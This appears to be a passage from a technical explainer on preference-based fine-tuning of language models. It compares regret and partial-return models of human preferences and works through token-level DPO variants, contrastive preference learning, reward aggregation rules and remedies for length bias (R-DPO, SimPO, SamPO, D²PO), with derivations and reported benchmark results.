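$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\big(\text{regret}(\tau_2) - \text{regret}(\tau_1)\big).$$

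Here $V^*$, $Q^*$ and $A^*$ are those of the policy that maximises expected return without a KL penalty. A segment has zero regret if every choice in it is a best choice, and each worse choice adds to the regret.

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) illustrate the difference with a grid in which every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Two agents take two steps each, one towards the goal and the other away from it. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so the partial return model predicts an even split. If the goal is $d$ steps away at the start, $V^*$ begins at $-d$. The agent that approaches ends at a value of $-(d-2)$, and its regret is $-d - (-2 - (d - 2)) = 0$. The agent that retreats ends at $-(d+2)$, and its regret is $-d - (-2 - (d+2)) = 4$, because each wrong step gives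 a reward of −1 and requires another step to undo it. The regret model therefore predicts that 98% of choices will favour the agent that approaches.

### Why complete responses cannot tell them apart

When transitions are deterministic, $Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ equals $r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1})$. Substituting this into the regret formula makes the intermediate values cancel:

$$\text{regret}(\tau) = V^*(s_1) - R(\tau) - V^*(s_{k+1}).$$

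Two complete responses to one prompt share $V^*(s_1)$, and $V^*(s_{k+1})$ is zero for both because nothing follows. So

$$\text{regret}(\tau_2) - \text{regret}(\tau_1) = R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2),$$

and the two models give the same probability. In the two-token example the best possible return is ln 4, so the regrets of *aa*, *ab*, *ba* and *bb* are 0, ln 4, ln 2 and ln 4. The chance of preferring *aa* to *ba* is $\sigma(\ln 2) = 2/3$, as it was under the summed rewards.

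The proof does not require $V^*$ to be the value function of the best policy. The values of any policy cancel in the same way, so summed advantages under an average or terrible policy would also give 2/3. A dataset of complete pairs therefore fits all of these accounts equally well. Anyone who only wants to train on such pairs does not need to choose between the accounts, but the pairs are no evidence of which one describes how people judge.

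### Where the predictions differ

The proof needs a shared start, a terminal end and deterministic transitions. Dropping any one of them separates the models.

Suppose that a length limit cuts off two responses to the same prompt. The final values no longer vanish, so the regret model counts how well each response could have continued. The two-token example shows this if people see only the first token. Neither *a* nor *b* earns a reward, so the partial return model predicts an even split. The best completion of *a* is worth ln 4 and the best completion of *b* is worth ln 2, so *a* has zero regret, *b* has a regret of ln 2, and the regret model predicts that people prefer *a* with probability 2/3. (The implied token rewards gave 62.5%, because they take the KL penalty into account.)

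Segments that start from different places cause the opposite problem, since the starting values no longer cancel. Knox and colleagues compare two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading for the wall but has not yet hit it. In the other, it escapes an imminent crash with a scrape. The scrape lowers the reward, so the partial return model predicts a preference for the clip in which the car is about to crash. A similar case in text would compare a paragraph that repairs a muddled proof with a harmless paragraph that leads a sound proof into a dead end.

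Dialogue has both of these complications as well as random transitions, so a poor choice can turn out well. For example, buying a winning lottery ticket has a high return, but it also has positive regret if the ticket was a bad bet. When a tool picks the second token of the two-token example by a coin flip, the DPO formula gives a preference probability of 1/2 between *aa* and *ab*, although their returns imply 4/5. The regret model also gives 1/2, because the language model chose the same first token both times. The DPO formula therefore fails under random transitions only if people judge outcomes rather than decisions.

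### What people do in experiments

Knox and colleagues tested the models on a delivery game with participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the game, a van moves around a 10-by-10 grid. It gains 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either ends the episode. Each move subtracts 1 or 2 points depending on the road surface, while coins add 1 point and roadblocks subtract 1. Participants learned these rules by playing, with the rewards expressed as dollars, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of short paths. After the team excluded people who had misunderstood the task, 1,812 preferences from 50 people remained.

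The team knew the true rewards, so they could compute the partial return and regret of every path and check which predicted people's choices better. They fitted one scaling factor for each model, then measured cross-entropy loss on held-out preferences. Regret predicted the choices better, but neither model predicted them well. The loss was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing 50% every time. At these losses, the partial return model gave the choices people made a typical probability of about 54%, and the regret model about 57%.

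A second, more direct analysis compared pairs with the same difference in partial return. People tended to prefer the path that improved the van's position more, with rank correlations of at least 0.3, an effect the partial return model cannot explain. When the training set had fewer than about 100 preferences, rewards learned under the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned under the partial return model. With 180 or more preferences, rewards learned under either model always led to near-optimal driving.

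However, the participants had just learned that the aim was to maximise the van's earnings over the whole delivery, which gave them a reason to look beyond the end of each path. They also knew the exact rewards and could see the destination, unlike someone reading half of an essay. The game was also deterministic, so the study could not distinguish people who judge decisions from people who judge where a path ends up.

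*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tests whether people can be steered towards either model. It uses the same kind of delivery game and compares each intervention with a control group.

| Intervention | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display each path's partial return or regret | 39–43 | Significant | Significant |
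| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| Teach it in one game, then use another game | 10 | Significant | None |
| Change only the question | 9 | Small but significant | Not significant |

The team asked the control group, "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage partial return, they asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and to encourage regret, they asked which reflected better decision-making. They suspect that calculating regret in an unfamiliar game tired people out, and participants' reports of how well they could focus support this. There was also less room to improve the fit to the regret model, because in the second game the control group's choices already fitted it better than the choices of people trained in partial return fitted the partial return model.

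Another experiment added tunnels that moved the van to a random place, which separates regret from what Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call the change in expected return, $R(\tau) + V^*(s_{k+1}) - V^*(s_1)$. Unlike regret, this quantity includes luck. The experimenters asked people which path they would prefer to start with, intending to encourage choices based on the change in expected return. The question did not shift choices significantly in that direction, but it did shift them significantly towards regret. The result is weak, with ten people per group, but it suggests that designers cannot reliably predict how people will understand a question.

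The studies suggest that regret better describes how people form preferences by default in these games, but their preferences also depend partly on the instructions. A developer who collects comparisons of partial responses should therefore tell annotators what to judge. For single complete responses, the fitted scores are the same whether preferences are assumed to measure reward or regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most language-model training uses single complete responses and that, to their knowledge, few training pipelines use preferences over several turns.

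Knox and colleagues also argue that choices based on regret can carry more information. Suppose a safe option pays 0 and a gamble has an even chance of losing 10 or winning some prize. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10. People who always pick the higher return will rank winning above safety and safety above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so their choices cannot show which option is better. The choices of people who always pick the lower regret do identify the better option. More generally, the 2022 paper proves that unlimited regret-based comparisons identify the optimal policies even when people never make random errors, whereas comparisons based on partial return may not. But the best policy under a KL penalty depends on *how much* better one token is than another, and perfectly consistent choices do not reveal that under either model.

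### Learning an advantage and calling it a reward

Knox and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when people judge by regret but a developer assumes they judge by partial return. The developer fits a function $g(s, a)$ whose sums best explain the choices, and calls it a reward. If the choices follow regret, the function that explains them is the optimal advantage $A^*$.

Mistaking the optimal advantage $A^*$ for a reward does not change the optimal policies. At every state, the best action has an advantage of zero and the others have negative advantages, so an agent maximises its total by taking the best action each time. In text generation, transitions are deterministic, so $A^*$ is the original reward plus potential-based shaping, with $V^*$ as the potential. The best policy under a KL penalty therefore stays the same too. The claim that reward models learn advantages rather than rewards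 is thus substantive only for fragments or single turns.

A learned $g$ contains errors, so its maximum at a state may not be exactly zero. In a gridworld, if $g$ has a slightly positive total around a loop, an agent that treats $g$ as a reward will circle forever, whereas an agent that picks the action with the highest $g$ ignores the total. The team compared these two uses of $g$ in 1,080 runs. Performance differed in 75 of them, and the sign of the best loop's total, together with whether the task called for finishing, correctly predicted the better method in 73. A language model cannot loop this way because text never returns to an earlier prefix, but a small positive error on every token would similarly favour longer responses.

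Knox and colleagues then apply this to chat models, treating a whole reply as one action and including the user's response in the next state. Developers of systems such as ChatGPT trained a reward model on comparisons of single replies, then trained the policy to give the highest-scoring reply at each turn, without regard to later turns. If the score is a reward, this amounts to setting the discount factor between turns to zero, and Knox and colleagues object that nobody justified that choice. The discount factor between tokens within a reply can still be 1. Comparisons of single replies can't determine the discount factor between turns, because a one-step sum contains no later reward to discount.

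If the score is an advantage, the objection doesn't apply, because an optimal advantage already includes the effect on later turns, and picking the highest one is correct for any discount factor. For example, a clarifying question may have a low reward because it gives the user nothing immediately, but a high advantage because the next reply will be better. The training code is the same whether the score is interpreted as a reward or an advantage.

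The second reading is true only if annotators favour the clarifying question because of the conversation it leads to, and anticipate that conversation reasonably well. The evidence that people judge by regret comes from games with a visible goal, and doesn't show that annotators judge dialogue this way. If they favour whichever reply looks most complete, the model will learn to neglect later turns, whatever the developer calls the score.

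### Contrastive preference learning

If people do judge by regret, a developer can train the policy on their choices without learning a reward first. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, start from the relation between advantages and probabilities in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices random: $A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of that incentive. Substituting this into the regret model gives the loss

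$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\Big(\sum_{\tau_w} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) - \sum_{\tau_l} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big)\right],$$

with one sum over the preferred segment and one over the dispreferred segment. With a KL penalty in place of the randomness incentive, $\alpha \log \pi$ becomes $\beta \log (\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the implied token reward. Setting $\gamma = 1$ and using complete responses to one prompt then gives the DPO loss. Hejna and colleagues derive DPO as a special case in another way, by treating each response as a segment of length one.

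The token-level derivation of DPO assumed that preferences depend on summed rewards, and it needed the soft values to cancel. Contrastive preference learning assumes that they depend on regret, so nothing has to cancel, and the same loss is valid for segments with different starts, unfinished responses and random transitions. But it also assumes that people measure regret against the same KL-penalised optimum that training aims for. If people compare the prefixes *a* and *b* in the two-token example, the loss sets the policy's probability of *a* equal to the share of people who prefer it. Under penalised regret that share is 62.5%, which matches the optimal policy's probability of choosing *a* first. Under ordinary regret it is about 66.7%, so the policy chooses *a* slightly too often. Annotators have no reason to think about a KL penalty, so some error of this kind seems likely.

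Hejna and colleagues tested contrastive preference learning on six simulated robot-arm tasks, mainly against P-IQL, which learns a reward from the preferences and then runs reinforcement learning on stored data. With one comparison for every two segments and direct access to the robot's state, contrastive preference learning did better on five of the six tasks. From camera images, it was about level with P-IQL on sparse comparisons and ahead on four tasks with dense ones. It trained in 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for P-IQL, and used 2.1 million parameters, compared with 9.6 million. However, the preferences were generated from a computed regret, so these experiments test the algorithm under its own assumption that preferences measure regret.

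Contrastive preference learning had mixed results with human preferences. It scored 109.1 against P-IQL's 88.6 on a simulated hopping robot with expert-level data, but 48.3 against 71.6 on a walking robot with lower-quality data. Hejna and colleagues point out that a single person labelled the walking data using rules planned in advance, which may not resemble regret.

They also found that, as in DPO, many policies achieve the same loss on a finite dataset, including some that favour actions absent from the data. To address this, they multiply the dispreferred segment's score by a number $\lambda$ below 1. Raising the log-probability of both segments equally then lowers the loss, whereas it has no effect on the original loss. This discourages the probabilities of both segments from falling together, which DPO allows. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) restates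 the same regret model and loss as background for learning safe policies from stored data.

### Token-level DPO

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, derive a loss for language models from advantages under the *reference* policy. Their method, TDPO, aims to control how far the model moves from the reference policy at each token. At every prefix $s$ it looks for the next-token probabilities that maximise

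$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\big[A^{\text{ref}}(s, z)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

The advantage $A^{\text{ref}}$ measures how good a token is if the reference policy writes the rest of the response. The solution, written $\pi^+$ here, is

$$\pi^{+}(z \mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid s)\, e^{Q^{\text{ref}}(s, z)/\beta}}{Z(s)}, \qquad Z(s) = \sum_z \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid s)\, e^{Q^{\text{ref}}(s, z)/\beta}.$$

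Solving for the action value gives $Q^{\text{ref}}(s, z) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^+(z \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid s)} + \beta \log Z(s)$. The normaliser $Z(s)$ differs at every prefix, whereas DPO has a single $Z(x)$. The preferred and dispreferred responses pass through different prefixes, so their normalisers do not cancel. Unlike the soft values, the normalisers also do not cancel along a single response, because $Q^{\text{ref}}$ contains the *average* value of the next prefix and not its $\beta \log Z$.

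Zeng and colleagues get rid of the normaliser by going back to the advantage. Subtracting the reference policy's average $Q^{\text{ref}}$ at a prefix removes $\beta \log Z(s)$, which is the same for every token there. It also subtracts the average implied reward, which equals $-\beta$ times a KL divergence. The result is

$$A^{\text{ref}}(s, a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^+(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi^+(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

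The sequential KL divergence of a response adds these divergences up over all its prefixes:

$$D_{\text{Seq}}(x, y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big).$$

Since summed advantages under any policy reproduce the Bradley–Terry probabilities for complete responses, Zeng and colleagues can put these sums into the preference formula. Write $u$ for the quantity inside DPO's logistic function, and let $\delta = \beta D_{\text{Seq}}(x, y_l) - \beta D_{\text{Seq}}(x, y_w)$. The first version of the loss is

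$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TDPO}_1} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(u - \delta)\big].$$

We can check this on the two-token example. Under the uniform reference policy, the prefix *a* is worth $\frac{1}{2}\ln 4 \approx 0.693$ and *b* is worth $\frac{1}{2}\ln 2 \approx 0.347$. Their exponentials are 2 and 1.414, so $\pi^+$ picks *a* first with probability $2/3.414 \approx 0.586$. Its second-token probabilities match the optimal policy's, 0.8 after *a* and 0.667 after *b*. For the pair *aa* and *ba*, $u$ is 0.529 and $\delta$ is −0.164, so $u - \delta = \ln 2$, which gives the correct preference of 2/3.

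So the loss fits the preferences exactly, but the policy is not optimal. The optimal policy picks *a* with probability 0.625. The policy $\pi^+$, which Zeng and colleagues call optimal, is optimal for their objective at each prefix, but it improves on the reference policy by only one step. It chooses each token as if the reference policy would write the rest, although the trained policy will. DPO and TDPO₁ can fit the same complete comparisons equally well but produce different policies, because they use different token rewards from the set that the comparisons allow. DPO's token rewards have zero soft value at every prefix, and TDPO₁'s average zero under the reference policy.

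In this example, the one-step policy achieves about 98% of the possible improvement in penalised return. But it can also rank the first tokens in the wrong order. If the return of *ab* drops to −ln 8, the reference policy does badly after *a*, because it picks *b* half the time. The one-step policy then picks *a* first with probability 1/3. The optimal policy still picks *a* first with probability 0.579, because it is more likely than the reference policy to follow it with another *a*. The same problem arises in a language model whenever a good opening requires a continuation that the reference policy rarely writes, as an ambitious proof strategy might.

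Zeng and colleagues changed the loss before running their main experiments. Minimising the TDPO₁ loss tends to increase the sequential KL divergence on the preferred response, which they considered a threat to stable training. The second version therefore treats that term as a constant when computing the gradient (a stop-gradient, written sg) and multiplies the correction by a weight $\alpha$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TDPO}_2} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(u - \alpha\big(\beta D_{\text{Seq}}(x, y_l) - \mathrm{sg}[\beta D_{\text{Seq}}(x, y_w)]\big)\Big)\Big].$$

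Neither change follows from the preference model. With the usual $\alpha = 0.5$, the formula gives a probability of 0.648 that *aa* is preferred to *ba* at the one-step policy, but the true probability is 0.667. Because of the stop-gradient, the updates also no longer follow the gradient of any predicted preference probability. TDPO₂ is best understood as DPO with an extra penalty for changing the model's behaviour along dispreferred responses.

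The main test used Pythia 2.8B and Anthropic's HH dataset, a public collection of human comparisons between assistant replies. The team first fine-tuned the model on the preferred replies. They then measured accuracy against the preferred replies in the test set, and diversity as the entropy of 25 sampled responses. They also included f-DPO, a DPO variant that uses forward KL divergence, which, like sequential KL, averages over the reference policy's choices.

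| Method | Accuracy (%) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| f-DPO, forward KL | 54.71 | 4.708 |
| DPO | 59.43 | 3.196 |
| TDPO₁ | 60.08 | 4.727 |
| TDPO₂ | 67.33 | 4.915 |

TDPO₂ beat DPO on both accuracy and diversity, and GPT-4 also preferred its answers on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions. These results are from 2024 and a small model. The derivation accounts for little of the gain in accuracy. TDPO₁, the loss that follows from the theory, improved on DPO by 0.65 percentage points, and the other 7.25 points came with the stop-gradient and the weight $\alpha$. Most of the gain in diversity appeared with TDPO₁, but f-DPO reached nearly the same entropy without a token-level preference model, so the direction of the KL divergence may be enough to explain that gain.

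## Combining token rewards by sum, average, discount or minimum

DPO and TDPO both score a response by adding up one number per token, so a longer response has more terms in its sum. The sum is one example of an aggregation function, which is any rule that turns token rewards into a sequence score. Some alternatives are meant to remove a bias towards length. Others reflect a different idea of quality, for example that a proof is only as good as its worst step.

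### Six rules and one example

Write $r_t$ for the reward on token $t$ of a response with $T$ tokens.

| Rule | Sequence score | Assumption about quality |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | $\sum_t r_t$ | Every token makes its own contribution |
| Average | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t r_t$ | Quality is a rate, so length alone is irrelevant |
| Discounted sum | $\sum_t \gamma^{t-1} r_t$ | Early tokens matter more |
| Soft maximum | $\eta \log \sum_t e^{r_t/\eta}$ | A few excellent tokens can carry a response |
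| Soft minimum | $-\eta \log \sum_t e^{-r_t/\eta}$ | A few bad tokens can ruin a response |
| Hard minimum | $\min_t r_t$ | Only the worst token counts |

The temperature $\eta$ controls how much the tokens with the most extreme rewards dominate the score. In *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proposed the average, soft maximum and soft minimum for text because summing positive rewards favours longer responses. They also multiply each score by the average length of the responses being compared. This doesn't change the ranking, but it makes the Bradley–Terry probabilities more extreme.

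Suppose response A has 10 tokens with a reward of 0.2 each, and response B has 30 tokens with a reward of 0.1 each. The last column shows A's score after the reward for one of its tokens drops to −1.

| Rule | A | B | A with one token at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.00 | 3.00 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Discounted sum, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 1.30 | 0.96 | 0.10 if first, 0.84 if last |
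| Soft maximum, $\eta = 0.1$ | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Soft minimum, $\eta = 0.1$ | −0.03 | −0.24 | −1.00 |
| Hard minimum | 0.20 | 0.10 | −1.00 |

B has the higher sum because it has three times as many tokens, but A has the higher average and discounted sum. B also has a slightly higher soft maximum, although all its tokens have lower rewards than A's. If every token has the same reward $r$, the soft maximum is $r + \eta \ln T$, which includes a bonus for length, and the soft minimum is $r - \eta \ln T$, which includes a penalty.

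A ranks below B under every rule because of its bad token. That token barely changes the soft maximum, whereas A's nine good tokens don't count under either minimum rule. Under the discounted sum, the bad token's effect depends on its position. Ignoring one weak word seems reasonable when scoring a slogan, but not when scoring a proof.

The choice of token rewards also matters when they are not simply summed. The earlier sections gave three sets of token rewards for the two-token example, all implying a 2/3 chance that people prefer *aa* to *ba*. They agree only because their differences cancel in an undiscounted sum. With a discount of 0.5, the chance is 58.6% for the original rewards, 64.6% for the implied rewards and 73.9% for the front-loaded rewards. With the hard minimum, it is 50%, 62.5% and 50%, respectively. A developer who uses anything other than a plain sum therefore needs token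 rewards that are individually correct, or needs to learn them under the same rule that will combine them.

### Yang and colleagues' comparison of four rules

Yang and colleagues learned token rewards under the same rule. They sampled several texts for each input, ranked them, and trained a network to give each token a reward between 0 and 1, so that the aggregated rewards reproduced the ranking. They then used the token rewards to train a language model. The *Appendix for “Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning”* compares four aggregation functions on CNN/DailyMail, a dataset of news articles with reference summaries, using the small T5-base model. The preferences came from Meteor, an automatic metric that compares a summary with the reference, rather than from people. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 measure how many single words and word pairs overlap with the reference,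 and ROUGE-L measures the longest shared sequence.

| Aggregation | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Meteor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 43.09 | 20.17 | 39.99 | 35.23 |
| Soft minimum | 42.92 | 20.01 | 39.84 | 34.88 |
| Sum | 42.86 | 19.92 | 39.76 | 34.74 |
| Soft maximum | 42.38 | 19.49 | 39.34 | 34.13 |

The average came first on all four metrics, but the differences are small. It beat the sum by 0.23 points of ROUGE-1, with standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.08 over three random seeds. Ordinary supervised training scored 41.1, so using any of these token rewards mattered more than which rule produced them.

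The experiment's design may explain why. The summariser learned from the reference summaries, with each token weighted by its reward divided by the summary's total reward. Dividing by the total removes most of the effect of length, so a reward network that gave higher rewards to long summaries would not directly train the summariser to write them.

The soft minimum was also a poor test of whether the worst token matters. Its default temperature of 2 is high for token rewards between 0 and 1, so the soft minimum nearly equals the average reward minus $2 \ln T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens. Doubling the length subtracts 1.39, more than the range of the token rewards, so a summary twice as long as another always scores lower. In effect, the experiment compared an average, a sum, and averages with strong length terms.

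### Length bias in DPO

At the start of training, DPO's implied token rewards are all zero, so length gives no advantage. But because DPO sums these rewards, raising each one by the same small amount increases a longer response's score more. When the preferred response is longer, slightly raising the rewards of all its tokens is therefore an easy way to widen the margin.

DPO often lowers the probability of both responses, which creates a second imbalance. Suppose every token in both responses has an implied reward of −0.01. If the preferred response has 300 tokens and the dispreferred one has 200, their scores are −3 and −2 and the loss is 1.31. If the lengths are swapped, the loss is 0.31. The gradient is 2.7 times as strong for the pair in which people preferred the longer response.

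In *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 1,000 random pairs during DPO training and found that the loss was large when the preferred response was the longer one and small when it was the shorter one. They conclude that DPO prioritises pairs that favour long answers, which makes the model wordier.

### Penalising, averaging and sampling

The most direct remedy is to charge for length. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, subtract $\alpha |y|$ from the reward in the training objective, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Solving for the original reward moves this term to the other side, and the loss of their method, R-DPO, becomes

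$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(u + \alpha |y_w| - \alpha |y_l|\big)\big],$$

where $u$ is the quantity inside DPO's logistic function. The plus sign on the preferred response's length may look wrong. If that response is 100 tokens longer and $\alpha = 0.01$, length already accounts for a lead of 1, so the policy has to learn only the rest of the preference. The score is still a sum, with $\alpha$ subtracted from every token reward. In the example of A and B, any charge above 0.05 per token puts A ahead.

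Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, use an average instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi(y_l \mid x) - m\right)\right].$$

SimPO scores a response as $\beta$ times the average log-probability of its tokens. The margin $m$ is the amount by which the preferred response's score should exceed the rejected one's. *RainbowPO* (2024) lists three differences between SimPO and DPO: length normalisation, the margin and the absence of a reference policy. Comparing SimPO with DPO therefore tests all three changes together.

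Meng and colleagues tested each method on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models that had only had supervised fine-tuning (Base) or were already instruction-tuned (Instruct). The scores below are length-controlled win rates from AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with its own. Length control corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers.

| Method | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct | Llama 3 Base | Llama 3 Instruct |
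|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| R-DPO | 17.4 | 27.3 | 17.6 | 41.1 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |
| SimPO with no margin | 16.8 | 30.9 | – | – |
| SimPO with a sum | 11.9 | 19.1 | – | – |

Replacing SimPO's average with a sum made it worse than DPO, and the model wrote long, repetitive text. Without a reference policy, the score is a sum of plain log-probabilities, which are always negative, so each extra token lowers it. A long preferred response therefore starts with a much lower score than a short rejected one, and training has to inflate its token probabilities to make up the difference. On held-out text, the rank correlation between length and average log-probability was 0.82 for the summed version, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. DPO falls in between because dividing by the reference probabilities removes part of the effect of length.

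But the correlation does not show how long a model's answers will be. Llama 3 Instruct's answers had an average length of 1,899 before training, 1,837 after DPO and 1,825 after SimPO, so both methods shortened them slightly. In tests with Mistral Base, the length rose from 931 to 1,569 after DPO and to 1,777 after SimPO. Averaging token rewards means that length alone no longer raises the reward, but extra text does not lower it either if that text is as good as the rest.

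Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, keep DPO's log-ratios but give both responses the same number of terms. Their method, SamPO, draws random sets of positions $S_w$ and $S_l$, each as large as the shorter response:

$$u_{\text{SamPO}} = \sum_{t \in S_w} \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{w,t} \mid s_t^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,t} \mid s_t^w)} - \sum_{t \in S_l} \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{l,t} \mid s_t^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,t} \mid s_t^l)}.$$

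The shorter response keeps all its tokens. Averaged over many draws, each response's score is its average implied token reward times the length of the shorter response. A response's score therefore depends on the length of the response it is compared with, whereas in the Bradley–Terry model each response has a single score.

### What an average costs

DPO's justification is that fitting the preferences also yields the policy with the highest reward after the KL penalty. That step requires the score to be the full log-ratio of the response. Suppose we keep the reference policy but average the log-ratios over the response's $T$ tokens. A policy that fits the preferences perfectly then satisfies

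$$\frac{\beta}{T} \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = r(x, y) - c(x), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{T (r(x,y) - c(x))/\beta},$$

where $c(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The optimal policy has no $T$ in the exponent.

If $\beta = 1$ and two responses both have rewards 0.1 above $c(x)$, the average-based policy multiplies the probability of a 10-token response by 2.7 and that of a 100-token response by about 22,000. The optimal policy would multiply both by the same factor, because their rewards are equal. When two responses have equal rewards below $c(x)$, the average-based policy reduces the probability of the longer one more.

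In the two-token example, every response has the same length, so averaging does less harm. The average-based policy gives *aa* a probability of 0.727 instead of the optimal 0.5, as if the KL penalty were half as strong. Doubling $\beta$ would correct this, but no single $\beta$ can correct it for responses of different lengths.

R-DPO doesn't have this problem, because its solution is the exact optimum of an objective that includes the length penalty. SimPO also drops the reference policy, so its loss contains no penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Meng and colleagues found that the KL divergence stayed fairly small anyway, which they attribute to a low learning rate, varied training data and the robustness of large models. They warn that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while the model degenerates.

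Shao and colleagues' tests suggest that this risk varies between models. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, Llama 3 8B scored 78.5% before preference training, 70.5% after DPO and 57.5% after SimPO, while Gemma 2 9B stayed between 87% and 89% throughout. When they trained Llama 3 on responses written by other models, SimPO's length-controlled win rate fell to 0.8%, but the same data did not cause a similar fall for Gemma or Mistral. Meng and colleagues also trained their Base models on responses written by other models without a collapse, so SimPO may be sensitive to its settings.

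### Discounting later tokens

Shao and colleagues' own method, D²PO, multiplies the implied reward at each position by a decaying weight:

$$u_{\text{D²PO}} = \sum_{t=1}^{|y_w|} \gamma^{t-1} \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{w,t} \mid s_t^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,t} \mid s_t^w)} - \sum_{t=1}^{|y_l|} \gamma^{t-1} \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{l,t} \mid s_t^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,t} \mid s_t^l)}.$$

Early tokens were chosen because DPO changes a model's next-token probabilities most near the start of a response. Later tokens are also easier to predict, with probabilities of up to about 0.9, so there is less to improve.

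The best setting was $\gamma = 0.98$. A token's weight then halves about every 34 tokens and falls below 2% after 200. The total weight never exceeds 50, which limits the effect of length. A 400-token response has four times as many tokens as a 100-token response but only 15% more total weight.

Unlike averaging, discounting preserves DPO's derivation, but the objective becomes discounted reward minus a discounted KL penalty. If $V^*$ is the soft value when each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, the implied token reward is $r(s_t, a_t) + \gamma V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$. Multiplying by $\gamma^{t-1}$ and summing makes the intermediate values cancel as before. Under this objective, rewards near the end of the response have less influence on earlier token choices. With $\gamma = 0.5$ in the two-token example, the optimal policy picks *a* first with probability 0.563 instead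 of 0.625, because the good ending that *a* makes possible counts for half as much.

Shao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for discounting. Let $H$ be the maximum length, $R$ the largest possible size of a token reward, $h = (1 - \gamma^H)/(1 - \gamma)$ the total weight, and $\varepsilon$ the average distance between the learned and optimal next-token probabilities. They prove that the learned policy's undiscounted return falls short of the best by at most

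$$2R\big[(H - h) + h^2 \varepsilon\big].$$

A smaller $\gamma$ neglects more of the response, which raises the first term, but it reduces the second term, where errors accumulate. They conclude that some $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1 gives the best bound, but this depends on $\varepsilon$. The bound is lowest when the total weight $h$ is $1/(2\varepsilon)$, which is 50 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. When $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(2H)$, it is best not to discount. The calculation holds $\varepsilon$ fixed, although changing $\gamma$ changes what the policy learns. It makes discounting plausible, but only experiments can determine the best $\gamma$.

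In those experiments, each model generated its own responses and a reward model picked the best and worst as a training pair. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were:

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral NeMo 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.6 | 53.4 | 53.3 |
| SamPO | 47.2 | 55.2 | 53.0 |
| SimPO | 50.3 | 58.4 | 55.0 |
| D²PO | 53.5 | 59.7 | 62.1 |

Four people also compared Gemma's answers after DPO and after D²PO on two benchmarks, with 200 comparisons each. They preferred D²PO in 67% and 69% of cases, counting ties as half a win. Values of $\gamma$ above 1, which favour later tokens, did worse than DPO.

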